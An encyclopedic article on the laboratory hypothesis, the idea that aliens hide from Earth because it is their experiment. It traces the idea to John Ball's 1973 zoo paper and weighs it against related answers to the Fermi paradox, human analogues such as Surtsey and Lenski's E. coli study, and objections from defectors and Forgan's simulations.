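# The Laboratory Hypothesis: Earth as an Alien Experiment

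## The Fermi paradox and the origin of the laboratory hypothesis

The laboratory hypothesis is one of many proposed answers to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that extraterrestrial civilizations are common and old and the absence of any sign of them. According to the hypothesis, such civilizations exist, know about Earth and stay out of sight because Earth is one of their experiments. The radio astronomer John A. Ball raised and dismissed the idea in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), a short paper in the planetary science journal *Icarus*. The paper focused on a milder proposal, the zoo hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations have set Earth aside and observe it without interacting. Little has been written specifically about the laboratory hypothesis since then, so most of the relevant arguments come from the larger literature on the zoo hypothesis.

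### The paradox

Over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?", and his colleagues understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits the engineer David Viewing with first making the paradox explicit, in 1975, and restates the reasoning with current numbers. Planets are common around stars, and the same physics and chemistry that produced life early in Earth's history operate everywhere. Technology took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth, which might suggest that it is rare even where life is common. But the average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about 7 billion years old, while Earth is only 4.5 billion. If life is common and technology takes roughly as long elsewhere as it did here, other technological civilizations should have an average head start on humanity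 of 2.5 billion years.

That is ample time to spread through the Galaxy. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, estimated that humanity could take over the Galaxy with unmanned probes in a few hundred thousand years, unless somebody else already has. This figure is optimistic, because the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and the probes would have to average about a third of the speed of light, including stops. Webb (2015), in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... WHERE IS EVERYBODY?*, a survey of seventy-five answers to Fermi's question, allows a few million years for colonization. The argument still holds at this slower pace, because a few million years fits into the head start hundreds of times over.

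Yet we see no sign of other civilizations. Astronomers have detected no radio signals from them, but have searched only a small part of what they could search. Earth itself is better evidence of their absence. Crawford argues that if another civilization had ever taken over the planet for its own purposes, humans would not be here with their evolutionary history intact.

A rough calculation in the same paper shows why Earth's history matters more than the radio silence. If one new technological civilization arose in the Galaxy every year and each lasted 1,000 years, only about 1,000 would exist today. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, so the silence would be unsurprising. But about 10 billion would have existed over the history of the Galaxy, and some of them would have had ample opportunity to reach the Solar System. The rate of one a year is deliberately generous,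 and Crawford thinks it is too high, probably because one or more of the biological steps toward technology is very improbable. If so, neither the zoo hypothesis nor the laboratory hypothesis is needed to explain the Fermi paradox.

Ball thought the silence deserved the kind of attention that the astronomer Heinrich Olbers gave to the dark night sky in the 1820s. Olbers pointed out that, under the cosmology of the time, the sky should be as bright as the surface of a star, so the cosmology had to be wrong somewhere. Ball conceded that the case for a conflict was not yet as strong with extraterrestrials, but he predicted that it would become strong once astronomers established that many planets orbit other stars and that life forms and evolves wherever it can. Astronomers have since found the planets, but nobody has established the claim about life, so the paradox still depends on a premise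 that a reasonable person can reject.

### Ball's argument for a zoo

When Ball wrote in 1973, the popular idea was that extraterrestrials were trying to talk to us and radio astronomers only had to listen well enough. He thought this unlikely and proposed the zoo hypothesis as the opposite view. Felton (2022), in *The Laboratory Hypothesis*, an article for the science news site IFLScience, quotes enough of Ball's paper for readers to follow his reasoning.

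The argument starts from how short human technological history is compared with the age of the Galaxy, so very few other civilizations can be at the same stage now. The rest are either primitive or far more advanced, perhaps at a level Earth will reach in a few million years.

Ball looked to the history of civilizations on Earth and supposed that technologically backward civilizations would mostly be destroyed, tamed or assimilated. He concluded that we need to consider only the most advanced, because they will be "in some sense, in control of the universe." If they wanted to interact with us, he reasoned, we would know about it.

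Ball noticed that humans sometimes hold back from using their power over weaker creatures. They set land aside as wilderness areas and wildlife sanctuaries, and they deliberately leave some uncontacted peoples alone. A more powerful civilization might keep Earth inside a similar reserve.

A zoo where the animals can see their keepers and beg from them is a poor place to learn how the animals live. In Ball's perfect zoo, the animals do not interact with their keepers and do not know they exist. The inhabitants of a planet kept as such a zoo would search the sky and find nothing, which would explain the silence.

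Ball argues mostly by analogy with human behavior, which he uses in two opposite ways. He assumes that strong civilizations take over weak ones, as human societies have done, but also that they leave Earth alone, as humans do with nature reserves. Humans have done both, so neither assumption is absurd, but Ball needs advanced civilizations to conquer their rivals and protect Earth. The analogy also supports more than he wanted, since humans keep animals on farms and in laboratories as well as in reserves. If human conduct is the guide to alien conduct, it gives no particular reason to expect aliens to treat Earth as a zoo rather than as a farm or a laboratory.

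### Where the laboratory comes in

Ball found the zoo hypothesis pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant, and would have preferred to believe that extraterrestrials want to talk. He thought the laboratory hypothesis was worse, and Felton reports that he introduced it as a "morbid and grotesque" variation on the zoo hypothesis in which we may be in "an artificial laboratory situation." Ball considered the idea outside the purview of science and did not pursue it.

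The laboratory hypothesis therefore entered the scientific literature as an aside. Most of the argument for the zoo hypothesis also supports it, since both assume that the other civilizations are very old, control the region and can hide. The two differ over Earth's purpose, because an experiment is meant to produce a result that somebody wants, while a reserve can serve its purpose even if nothing interesting ever happens in it.

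Ball's two adjectives are a reaction to that purpose, and they are no evidence against it. A hypothesis can be grotesque and true.

### The scale of ten answers

Ball returned to the subject in talks during the early 1980s and published a short version in 1985, in the proceedings of an International Astronomical Union symposium. By then he thought his colleagues should be asking why we are unaware of extraterrestrial intelligence, rather than how we can become aware of it. He sorted the possible answers into ten categories. The right-hand column below gives the headings from his 2004 revision of *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, which kept the same ten.

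| | Why are we unaware of other civilizations? | Ball's heading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are none: Earth has the only life, or humanity is the most developed | Science: popular views |
| 2 | They exist but are very primitive, and do not know we are here | Science: popular views |
| 3 | They are at about our level, suspect we might be here and might like to talk | Science: SETI views |
| 4 | They know we are here and would like to talk, if they could get our attention | Science: SETI views |
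| 5 | They know we are here and do not care | Science: unpopular view |
| 6 | We are of some interest, and a few of their scientists study us discreetly | Science: zoo hypothesis |
| 7 | We are interesting, and they study us in some detail but inconspicuously | Science: zoo hypothesis |
| 8 | They study us and occasionally dabble in our affairs | Philosophy and religion |
| 9 | We are an experiment in their laboratory ("Petri-dish Hypothesis") | Philosophy and religion |
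| 10 | A supernatural god exists | Philosophy and religion: popular view |

(SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in practice mostly the search for radio signals.)

Ball rejected the first answer because nothing about Earth's situation seemed special enough to make humanity unique, though he admired its defenders for asking the right question. Answers 2 to 4 were the popular ones among radio astronomers, but he thought they badly underestimated what an old civilization could do. He argued that the Sun, the Earth and humanity are all conspicuous, and that humans will certainly start cataloging life in the Galaxy as soon as they can, so he saw no reason to expect less of others. He called answer 5, indifference, likely but very unpopular, since people enjoy feeling important.

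The zoo hypothesis appears twice on the scale, and the two versions differ only in how much attention the observers give us. Answer 8 is the first in which they act on us. The laboratory hypothesis comes after it, immediately before God. Ball considered answer 8 and those after it to be outside science, which he said was very different from calling them wrong.

In 1973 the laboratory hypothesis was a variation on the zoo hypothesis, but it had now become a separate category, with occasional interference between the two. *Aliens on Earth* (2012), a paper on reports of close encounters, instead treats discreet study, occasional dabbling and the laboratory as weaker or stronger versions of one zoo hypothesis, because in each the equivalent of scientists is pursuing knowledge. That grouping is reasonable if motive is what matters. Ball's classification, based on what the aliens do to us, is more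 useful for asking whether human science can investigate the idea at all.

In the 1985 paper, Ball reasoned that if somebody out there could squash us like a bug and has not done so, then either we are worth more to them alive or we are not much of a nuisance. He was writing about the zoo hypothesis, but his reasoning fits the laboratory hypothesis at least as well, because the subject of an experiment is worth more alive while the experiment runs.

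Ball never favored the laboratory hypothesis himself. In the 2004 revision he leaned toward answer 6, in which a few specialists find Earth worth their attention and ordinary aliens have never heard of us. He compared us to *Eciton burchelli*, a species of army ant that the biologist E. O. Wilson knows and cares about but Bill Clinton does not. In the same note he also called some combination of the categories the most likely answer, with one civilization perhaps in category 7 and another in category 2. The two statements are consistent if answer 6 describes the civilizations that have noticed Earth and the other categories describe the rest, but Ball does not say so, and it would be a mistake to read his preference for answer 6 as a firm conclusion.

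### What later writers made of it

*Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System* (2021) reports that Ball's article on the zoo hypothesis received more citations in the preceding decade than in the 35 years after it appeared. Crawford considers deliberate hiding the most plausible way to reconcile a Galaxy full of civilizations with the lack of evidence for them, but doubts that many independent civilizations would all follow the same rules.

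The laboratory hypothesis has received far less attention. Webb credits Ball with the zoo idea and gives it its own entry, the seventh of the seventy-five. He calls it the "zoo scenario" because he thinks a hypothesis should be testable and this one is not. He mentions the laboratory only in a single parenthetical sentence, saying that variants of the zoo were less appealing and that the laboratory scenario would make us the subjects of experiments. Two other relatives of the zoo, the interdict and planetarium hypotheses, get full entries. Webb raises no objection specific to the laboratory, so his brevity is hard to read as a considered verdict.

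### Earlier versions

The idea that someone has set Earth aside predates both Ball and Fermi's question. The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky stated the paradox in 1933 and proposed that "perfect heavenly beings" consider humanity not yet ready for a visit. Webb sees the beginnings of the zoo hypothesis in this, since the beings leave Earth alone so that its people can develop toward perfection. A darker version had already appeared in fiction. In Edmond Hamilton's story "The Earth-Owners," which *Weird Tales* published in 1931, living black clouds descend from space on Boston and kill everyone in the streets. A character who has been reading Charles Fort, the American collector of unexplained events, suggests that Earth is a farm or a game preserve and that the clouds have come for their stock. Glowing spheres then arrive and destroy the clouds. According to the blogger MPorcius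 (2021), in *Edmond Hamilton*, the spheres turn out to be kindly owners, under whose protection humanity may one day grow up to be their equal.

Tsiolkovsky's beings are waiting for us to improve, Hamilton's clouds want prey and the spheres want to protect their charges. Neither case is a laboratory, because none of these aliens is trying to find anything out. The same goes for Eric Frank Russell's novel *Sinister Barrier* (1939), which took its premise from Fort's line "I think we're property." The owners in it are parasites that feed on human beings, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Russell, Eric Frank*. Aliens who secretly run the world are common enough in fiction to have their own entry in the encyclopedia, *Secret Masters*, and most of its examples concern control or guardianship. One example, Douglas Adams's *The Hitch Hiker's Guide to the Galaxy* (1979), comes close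 to Ball's petri dish, though it appeared six years after his paper. Its alien masters take the form of mice and experiment on the human scientists who think they are experimenting on the mice.

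## What the hypothesis says and how it differs from similar proposals

Ball never defined the laboratory hypothesis with any care. The statement that "we are an experiment in their laboratory," as Ball put it in 1985, gives the experimenters no reason to hide, and an answer to the Fermi paradox needs one. Four conditions make the idea precise enough to discuss:

1. Extraterrestrials exist and know about Earth.
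2. They study Earth to answer a question.
3. To get a reliable answer, they control conditions on Earth or keep outside influences away from it.
4. They conceal themselves, because disclosure would contaminate the result.

Contamination here means any influence that would spoil the experiment's results, including the subjects' knowledge that someone is studying them. Psychologists face the same problem. People behave differently when they know what an experimenter is looking for, so researchers sometimes hide a study's purpose until it is over.

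Ball's nickname for the idea, the "Petri-dish Hypothesis," does not fit the condition about concealment, because microbiologists do not hide from bacteria. In his 2004 revision, Ball argued that typical extraterrestrials are so far ahead of us that we should compare ourselves to mollusks or trilobites. He thought we are unaware of them either because they are hiding, which would mean that they care about us, or because we are not yet clever enough to know they are there. If we are too primitive to notice experimenters, they could work in plain sight. Our ignorance would then explain the silence whatever they were doing, so the experiment helps to explain it only if it gives them a reason to hide.

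### Watching and interfering

In an observational laboratory, the experimenters isolate Earth and record what happens without intervening. In an interventionist laboratory, they set Earth's starting conditions or alter events on it.

The observational laboratory is hard to tell from a zoo. Ball counted detailed but inconspicuous study as part of the zoo hypothesis, and later writers have also mixed the two ideas. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen 2015) considers how a million-year-old civilization might observe a younger one. Watching all of human civilization, which is about 10,000 years old, would take up one percent of the older civilization's history. The introduction to the essay compares the zoo hypothesis to the way humans study animals "in controlled settings," which sounds more like a laboratory than a wildlife reserve.

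The difference in purpose would matter most when something went wrong. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, keepers who wanted to preserve humanity would deflect it, but scientists who wanted to know how long technological civilizations last would let it hit, because an impact is one way such civilizations can end. An experiment also finishes when the experimenters have their answer, while a reserve can go on indefinitely.

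Many scientists call a study an experiment only if the investigator changes something, so they would not count pure observation. The observational laboratory can meet that standard if the isolation is the change. For example, an old civilization might let some young planets meet their neighbors, isolate others such as Earth, and compare how they develop.

In an interventionist laboratory, the experimenters might only set the starting conditions, for example by choosing a planet and putting the first microorganisms on it. Everything after that would happen naturally, and human accounts of evolution and history could be entirely correct. Alternatively, the experimenters might keep altering events to see how their subjects respond. This differs from what Ball called "dabbling," because dabblers need not be trying to learn anything. An alien missionary, for example, would be dabbling unless it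 started its religion on one continent in order to compare that continent with another.

A speculative post on an internet forum in 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, gives an example of continuing intervention. The writer supposed that aliens might nudge a few influential people toward world peace at critical moments. The post suggested the United Nations' call for a global ceasefire as one possible occasion, but denied that aliens had caused the disease. In the comments, the writer added that the aliens might not let humans build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Ordinary politics can explain both the ceasefire call and its failure, so neither is evidence for the idea.

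Aliens who nudged us toward peace would mean well, a possibility that Ball passed over when he called the laboratory "grotesque." Humans run experiments to help their subjects as well as to exploit them, and a medical trial can greatly benefit its participants. Older civilizations might want to learn what stops young ones from destroying themselves, and they might be testing a remedy on Earth. Even then, humanity could be in the untreated group that a trial often needs for comparison. The aliens would also be experimenting without our consent, which they could not request without revealing themselves.

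### Four cases on Earth

Some familiar human arrangements, including Ball's own examples of nature reserves and uncontacted peoples, show how much the four conditions demand.

The managers of an ordinary nature reserve know about its animals and keep hunters and builders out, but they do this to protect the animals, which they can do without asking a scientific question or hiding. Some reserves come closer to a laboratory. The volcanic island of Surtsey rose from the sea off Iceland in 1963, and the authorities closed it to almost everyone except scientists, who wanted to see how life colonizes bare rock. When visiting researchers found a tomato plant that had sprouted from human waste, they removed it. Surtsey therefore meets the conditions about knowledge, a question and control. It lacks only concealment, which isn't needed for studying plants and seabirds.

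Uncontacted peoples fit the definition less well. Indian law forbids anyone to go within five nautical miles of North Sentinel Island, in the Andaman Islands, whose inhabitants have violently resisted most visitors. The authorities know about the islanders and shut out outside influence, but mainly to protect them from disease and intrusion, not to preserve an experiment. The authorities also don't hide, and the islanders have seen boats and helicopters and shot arrows at both. The islanders therefore know that other people exist and have no Fermi paradox, which is a problem for Ball's analogy.

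The biologist Richard Lenski's experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* is the closest match to Ball's petri dish. Lenski started it on February 24, 1988, to see how repeatable evolution is. Its 12 populations descend from a single strain and live in separate flasks under the same conditions. Every day, researchers move one percent of each population into fresh medium, and every 500 generations, or about 75 days, they freeze a sample.

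The frozen samples are the most important control. Researchers can revive the ancestors and make them compete directly with their descendants to measure how much the descendants have improved. Half of the populations also carry a genetic marker that changes the color of their colonies, which can help the team detect contamination between flasks. In 2003 one flask turned unusually cloudy, and the researchers first suspected a foreign microbe. Genetic tests showed that the bacteria were their own and had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical in the medium that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present. The researchers then restarted that population from earlier frozen samples to see whether the ability would evolve again.

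Lenski's experiment meets the conditions about knowledge, a question and control better than most studies of humans could. As on Surtsey, the subjects cannot know anything, so the researchers have no need to hide. Researchers need to hide only when their subjects are intelligent enough that knowing about the experiment would change their behavior. For most of Earth's history, alien experimenters could have worked as openly as Lenski does.

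An experiment on people shows that the four conditions are consistent with each other. In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma to study how groups come into conflict and make peace. They split the boys into two groups and at first kept each group unaware of the other. They then set the groups against each other in competitions, and finally gave them problems that they could solve only together. The camp was an interventionist laboratory with continuing intervention. The boys did not know that they were in an experiment, and the researchers hid their role while remaining in full view by posing as camp staff. However, hiding an experiment from 22 children for three weeks is much easier than hiding one from everyone on Earth.

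### The zoo, the interdict and the planetarium

Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, groups several proposals similar to the laboratory hypothesis under the name "solipsist" solutions. Their supporters suppose that extraterrestrials are or have been nearby, and that we miss them because our observations are limited. The laboratory hypothesis is not on his list but belongs there. The table compares it with the most similar proposals.

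| Proposal | What the aliens want | What they hide | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | The answer to a question | Themselves and the experiment | Earth, perhaps with other planets for comparison |
| Zoo | To preserve us or watch us | Themselves | Earth and its surroundings |
| Interdict | To keep an agreement among civilizations | Themselves | Every planet with life |
| Planetarium | To make the universe look empty | The real sky | Everything humans can observe |
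| Directed panspermia | To start life on another planet, for any of several reasons | Nothing, necessarily | Any planet they seeded |

A zoo need not involve scientists, and the name also suggests a public that comes to be amused, as Sobkowicz (2012) points out in *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?*, a paper dated April 1 and apparently not meant very seriously. Keepers and experimenters would also have different reasons for hiding. Keepers might hide to protect the animals. Ball quoted the astronomers Thomas Kuiper and Mark Morris, who argued in 1977 that full contact with a superior civilization would abort our development, because we could be taught what we would otherwise discover. Ball, who preferred research to being a perpetual pupil, thought avoiding contact was probably good for both sides. Experimenters would hide to protect their data, and any benefit to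 the subjects would be incidental unless the experiment was meant to help them.

Ball also saw little danger that contact would destroy human culture, because he thought only civilizations of similar age can really exchange ideas. This fits badly with the worry about teaching, since aliens too advanced to exchange ideas with us would have trouble teaching us everything they know. Either way, the experimenters would have reason to hide, because even brief, harmless contact could ruin an experiment.

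The interdict hypothesis, which Martyn Fogg proposed in 1987, holds that a galaxy-wide agreement puts all life-bearing planets off limits, not just Earth. In Fogg's account, the ban on our Solar System began billions of years ago, when visitors found primitive organisms here. Ćirković treats the zoo and interdict hypotheses together as a uniform policy of avoiding newcomers for ethical, prudential or practical reasons. He doesn't include curiosity, although Fogg thought that old civilizations would value living planets as sources of information. An interdict needs many civilizations to agree, whereas a single civilization could run a laboratory if it controlled access to Earth. An interdict could still include a laboratory if its parties allowed research by permit, as park authorities do.

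In a zoo or a laboratory, the stars can be exactly what they seem and the aliens only have to hide themselves, but in the planetarium hypothesis they also fake the universe we observe. *The Planetarium Hypothesis* (Baxter, 2001) suggests that we live in an artificial universe, perhaps a kind of virtual reality, designed to give us the illusion that the universe is empty. Experimenters could use the same method to conceal themselves. Isaac Asimov's story "Ideas Die Hard" (1957) combines a planetarium with a laboratory, though the experimenters are human. The first astronauts to fly around the Moon find that its far side is a huge canvas propped up with lumber, because their flight is a simulation that psychologists are using to study how a crew would cope.

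Ćirković's list also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation hypothesis, that we may be living in a computer simulation. It can explain the silence without anyone hiding, since whoever runs the simulation may have left other civilizations out. The programmers might well be running an experiment, but they need not be extraterrestrials.

### Directed panspermia as an experiment

Directed panspermia is the deliberate seeding of a planet with microorganisms by a civilization elsewhere. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed it in 1973, in the same issue of *Icarus* as Ball's zoo paper. According to Ćirković, they meant it partly as a joke and partly to draw attention to real problems with the theories of the time about how life began.

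They did offer two pieces of evidence, though both are weak. Life on Earth shares essentially one genetic code, as it would if it all descended from a single batch of microorganisms, but a single native ancestor would explain this just as well. Many enzymes also depend on molybdenum, which is scarce in Earth's crust. This would be less surprising if life began somewhere richer in the metal, but biochemists have more conventional explanations.

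Even good evidence that life on Earth was seeded would not show that Earth is a laboratory. Webb lists three possible motives: the seeders may have been preparing planets for colonists who never came, performing "grand astrobiological experiments," or trying to save their genetic material from a catastrophe. Earth would be a laboratory only if the seeding was an experiment and somebody is still collecting the results. If the experimenters died out or lost interest two billion years ago, we don't need to suppose that anyone is hiding to explain the silence around Earth. Ćirković finds it very hard to see how anyone could test whether the seeding was intentional, and establishing a particular motive would be harder still.

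Ćirković also objects that a civilization that seeded Earth would presumably have seeded other planets. Evolution should have gone faster on some of them than it did here, so we ought to see signs of more advanced civilizations. If the seeding was an experiment, the experimenters would have a reason to keep the planets apart, as Lenski does with his flasks. But they would have to contain Earth and every planet where evolution was ahead, including any whose inhabitants could already travel between the stars.

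## Whether an experiment on Earth would explain the silence

The laboratory hypothesis explains the silence only if five things are true: somebody who could run the experiment exists, Earth is worth studying, contact would spoil the study, the experimenters can hide, and nobody else gives them away. Even if each is plausible, the combination could easily be unlikely. For example, if each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three, though nobody knows the real figures.

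Almost all the published arguments about these premises concern the zoo and interdict hypotheses, and some of them work differently for a laboratory.

The argument for the first premise is also the argument for the paradox. Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, imagined fusion-powered ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light and concluded that the Galaxy should be either essentially empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. Earth would lie in some civilization's territory if the Galaxy were colonized. An empty Galaxy would have no experimenter, and its emptiness would be enough to explain the silence.

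### Why anyone would study Earth

Fogg supported the interdict hypothesis with a simple computer model of how the first civilizations arise, expand and meet. Depending on the settings, the Galaxy ended up with a few large empires or many small ones, but it always filled up before the Solar System formed. Fogg supposed that civilizations then lose the urge to expand and turn to communicating with each other, and that knowledge becomes their most valuable resource. If colonists overran a living planet, what could be learned from it would be lost for good.

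Colonists would give up little by leaving planets with life alone. Fogg suggested that only 0.6 percent of stars have such a planet, and people who live in space arks could settle around the rest. The figure is debatable, but in a Galaxy of 100 billion stars it would mean 600 million planets with life. An interdict covers all of them, but a laboratory needs only some, so Earth's inclusion seems a coincidence. The reply is that colonists would probably have taken any planet outside the experiment, so its inhabitants would not be wondering why the Galaxy seems empty.

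Critics also call the motive human-centered. Webb asks why aliens should be interested in a species like us, rather than in dolphins, monkeys or bees. In *Oumuamua Is Not a Probe Sent to our Solar System*, the astronomer Ben Zuckerman objects that the zoo hypothesis puts humans at the center, because otherwise the aliens would have nobody to hide from. He thinks this violates the Copernican principle, the assumption that our place in the universe is not special.

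The charge is weaker against Fogg, whose aliens value a planet that has only primitive organisms. Experimenters might likewise care about the whole history of life on Earth and regard humans as one late result, just as citrate-eating bacteria were a result of Lenski's experiment but not the reason he started it. Even if humans mattered little to the experiment, they would still matter to the concealment.

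A very old civilization might also have nothing left to learn. One reader of Nielsen's essay on the zoo hypothesis argued that it would have finished all the sciences long ago, including any that studying humans could inform. Another suggested that evolution may depend too much on chance to model, so even advanced observers would have to watch it happen. That would give them a reason to run an experiment, and it is why Lenski's team had to rerun evolution instead of calculating the result.

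### Why the experimenters would not just ask

Kuiper and Morris worried that full contact would abort our further development. Keepers who wanted to protect us would therefore have a reason to stay away. Experimenters would too, because a civilization that has absorbed alien science can no longer show what it would have discovered by itself.

Another of Nielsen's readers pointed out that the most efficient way to learn about an inhabited world is to talk to its inhabitants. The strength of this objection depends on what the experimenters want to know. If they want to know how life on Earth works chemically, they could study a few microbes and then contact us. Secrecy is essential only for a question such as how a civilization develops when it believes it is alone. The laboratory hypothesis therefore has to assume that the aliens are studying a question of this kind.

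Aliens with no curiosity about us might be just as quiet as aliens running an experiment. *Interstellar Contact in an Evolving Universe*, a later paper by Kuiper, repeats a suggestion from his work with Morris that advanced civilizations may be ignoring us rather than avoiding us. Indifference is a simpler explanation for the silence, but it does not explain why nobody has colonized Earth, because settlers who did not care about us would have had no reason to leave the planet alone.

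### Hiding from dinosaurs

Ethical aliens might keep their distance from intelligent life, but Webb asks why nobody settled Earth during most of its history, when it had only single-celled organisms.

In *Why SETI Will Fail*, Zuckerman (2019) develops a similar objection in more detail. He expects every technological civilization to build space telescopes that can analyze the atmospheres of distant planets. Oxygen built up in Earth's atmosphere about 2 billion years ago, and astronomers elsewhere could have recognized ever since that the planet has life. In that time, millions of Sun-like stars have passed within a few hundred light-years of us. Any civilization around one of them would have found Earth and become curious about its life. A telescope cannot reveal whether that life uses proteins, so the civilization would have sent a ship. Even a voyage of 1,000 years would take far less time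 than waiting a billion years for humans to invent radio.

When they arrived, the visitors would have found microbes or dinosaurs and had no reason to hide from them. Zuckerman expects the visitors would have stayed, as the Polynesians who discovered Hawaii did. By the time humans appeared, the aliens or their machines would have been visibly spread across the Solar System.

An experiment that began at the microbial stage would answer both Webb's and Zuckerman's objections. The Polynesians settled islands because they wanted somewhere to live, but scientists who work on Surtsey go home afterwards and remove any tomato plants they have introduced. Experimenters who wanted to see what life on Earth would do by itself would ban settlement from the start, because colonists would bring foreign organisms and use up resources. Even in the time of the dinosaurs, when they had no one to hide from,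 they would have avoided leaving mines and machinery for a later species to find.

This answer also requires the experimenters to have planned for intelligent subjects, or at least allowed for them, billions of years before there were any, and to have kept to the plan. In a later paper, Kuiper reports that Clifford Singer, another participant in the debate, doubted that a civilization would observe a taboo on contact continuously for perhaps a billion years. A billion years is more than 20 million times as long as Lenski's experiment has run.

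The astronomer Amri Wandel has proposed a much shorter period of concealment. *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), an article on the interstellar exploration blog Centauri Dreams, describes his idea that aliens interested mainly in technological societies would need to keep away for only a few thousand years, or perhaps a few hundred. Experimenters could then have removed traces of their presence shortly before humans arrived. But this would not explain why nobody colonized Earth earlier, and the removal must have been thorough enough for geologists to miss it.

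Experimenters might also have watched from home. Zuckerman's 'Oumuamua paper considers an array of telescopes about as wide as the distance from Earth to the Moon, in a planetary system 5 parsecs (16 light-years) away. In visible light, such an array could in principle distinguish features on Earth about 200 meters across. Experimenters could then follow the growth of cities without leaving anything in the Solar System for us to find. They could not study cells or read printed text this way, and somebody would still have to keep other visitors out.

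### One defector is enough

A single message or spacecraft from any civilization would end the experiment, even if all the others kept quiet. If 1,000 civilizations each had an independent 99 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 1 in 23,000. Sobkowicz adds that the aliens would have to prevent accidents. Critics use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that civilizations with separate origins would all behave alike.

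Civilizations would be more likely to agree if they had all learned from the same teacher. Thomas Hair suggested in 2011 that the first civilization in the Galaxy might have been that teacher. He assumed that the dates when civilizations arise follow a bell curve. The first is at the far edge of the curve, so it may wait a long time for the second, up to 300 million years in Hair's simulations. It could then teach its rules to each newcomer, and the newcomers could pass them on.

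The astronomer Duncan Forgan objected that Hair had considered time but not distance. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested each link in this "chain of culture" with a simple quantity:

H = c²T² − D²

T is the time between the appearance of one civilization and the next, D is the distance between them, and c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilization can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it. If H is negative, the younger civilization has time to form its own views first, and the chain breaks. For example, a civilization 10,000 light-years from its predecessor must arise at least 10,000 years later for the link to hold.

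Forgan first placed between 100 and 10,000 civilizations at random around a ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs (about 23,000 to 29,000 light-years) from the center of the Galaxy. He ran each of five combinations of settings 10,000 times. The first civilization sometimes had a head start of about 2 billion years, but H kept switching between positive and negative, and the chain broke repeatedly. He then used a more realistic simulation of the Galaxy's stars and planets, with 30 runs in which complex life was rare and 30 in which it was more common. The chain broke at least once in every run where complex life was rare, and H was negative for most links where it was more common.

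The first set of results is hard to reconcile with its inputs. Light crosses the ring in less than 60,000 years. With 10,000 civilizations and the widest bell curve Forgan used, new civilizations would appear almost 400,000 years apart on average even at the busiest time, so most links should hold. Some would appear close together by chance, so a chain of 10,000 would break hundreds of times, but a chain of 100 would usually survive intact.

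Forgan's later model gives a better reason for doubt because it allows for civilizations dying out. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) had the earliest civilization lead a group. Others joined if its signals could reach them in time and both sides were still alive. Any civilization left out started its own group. He ran each combination of settings 30 times.

When civilizations in Forgan's model lasted 100,000 years and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of 100 million years, each formed its own group unless there were more than 300 civilizations. When Forgan cut the standard deviation to 1 million years and included more than 1,000 civilizations, there were still about three groups. A single "Galactic Club" required an average lifetime of at least 250,000 years and formed much more easily when civilizations arrived close together in time.

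Forgan concluded that the Galaxy would probably contain several "Galactic Cliques." Earth might lie among civilizations that ban contact, but neighboring civilizations could ignore the ban. The model shows only who could have influenced whom, and Forgan accepted that separate cliques might reach an agreement later. He thought any uniform policy was most likely imposed by political or military means.

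### One civilization in control

Kuiper and Morris had already answered the problem of defectors for the zoo hypothesis in the 1970s by arguing that only the civilization that controls our part of the Galaxy has to observe the taboo.

Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, describes how one civilization might gain such control. Its probes travel at 1 percent of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light-years. At each stop they spend about 1,000 years building a factory that sends out more probes. A 100-light-year hop and the construction that follows therefore take about 11,000 years, and the probes can explore the whole Galaxy in roughly 10 million years.

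If civilizations arise more than 10 million years apart and last long enough, the first can explore everything before it has a rival, and then control later ones. If they arise more often, several may divide the Galaxy into zones. For example, if a new one appears every 1,000 years, their probes will cover most of the Galaxy once civilizations last about 460,000 years on average. A foreign probe would use so much energy slowing down that the owner of a zone would see it coming. It would also arrive short of fuel, so the owner could quarantine or disable it. Barlow argues that the two civilizations might negotiate a border. In either case Earth would lie in the zone of just one civilization, which he says weakens some of the objections to the zoo hypothesis.

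This is probably the best reply to the problem of defectors, and it suits a laboratory better than a galaxy-wide interdict. But a civilization outside the border could still send Earth a radio message without permission, and the owner would have to block or jam it. Stars also move relative to each other as they orbit the center of the Galaxy. The Sun has completed about 20 orbits since it formed, so the owner's zone would have had to move with it, or each new owner would have had to continue the experiment.

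A single civilization that owned the whole Galaxy would avoid the problem of borders, but it might not stay united. Barlow's probes take instructions from home through a chain of relays, and a probe on the far side of the Galaxy could wait more than 100,000 years for an answer to a question. Over billions of years, distant branches of the civilization could come to differ as much as separate civilizations do, and any of them could become the defector.

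### The rest of the sky

Even perfect isolation of Earth would explain why nobody visits or contacts us, but not why we see no signals or large engineering projects elsewhere in the Galaxy. Webb makes this objection to the zoo hypothesis, arguing that keeping Earth free from development is much easier than stopping all activity for our sake. Ćirković describes the zoo and interdict policies as including a ban on "visible manifestations," but such a ban makes the policy far more demanding.

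A laboratory would need the same ban, because seeing another civilization would contaminate an experiment on people who believe they are alone. The ban would also have to start very early. The builders of a structure 30,000 light-years away would have had to darken it 30,000 years ago, when humans were painting caves, to keep today's telescopes from seeing it.

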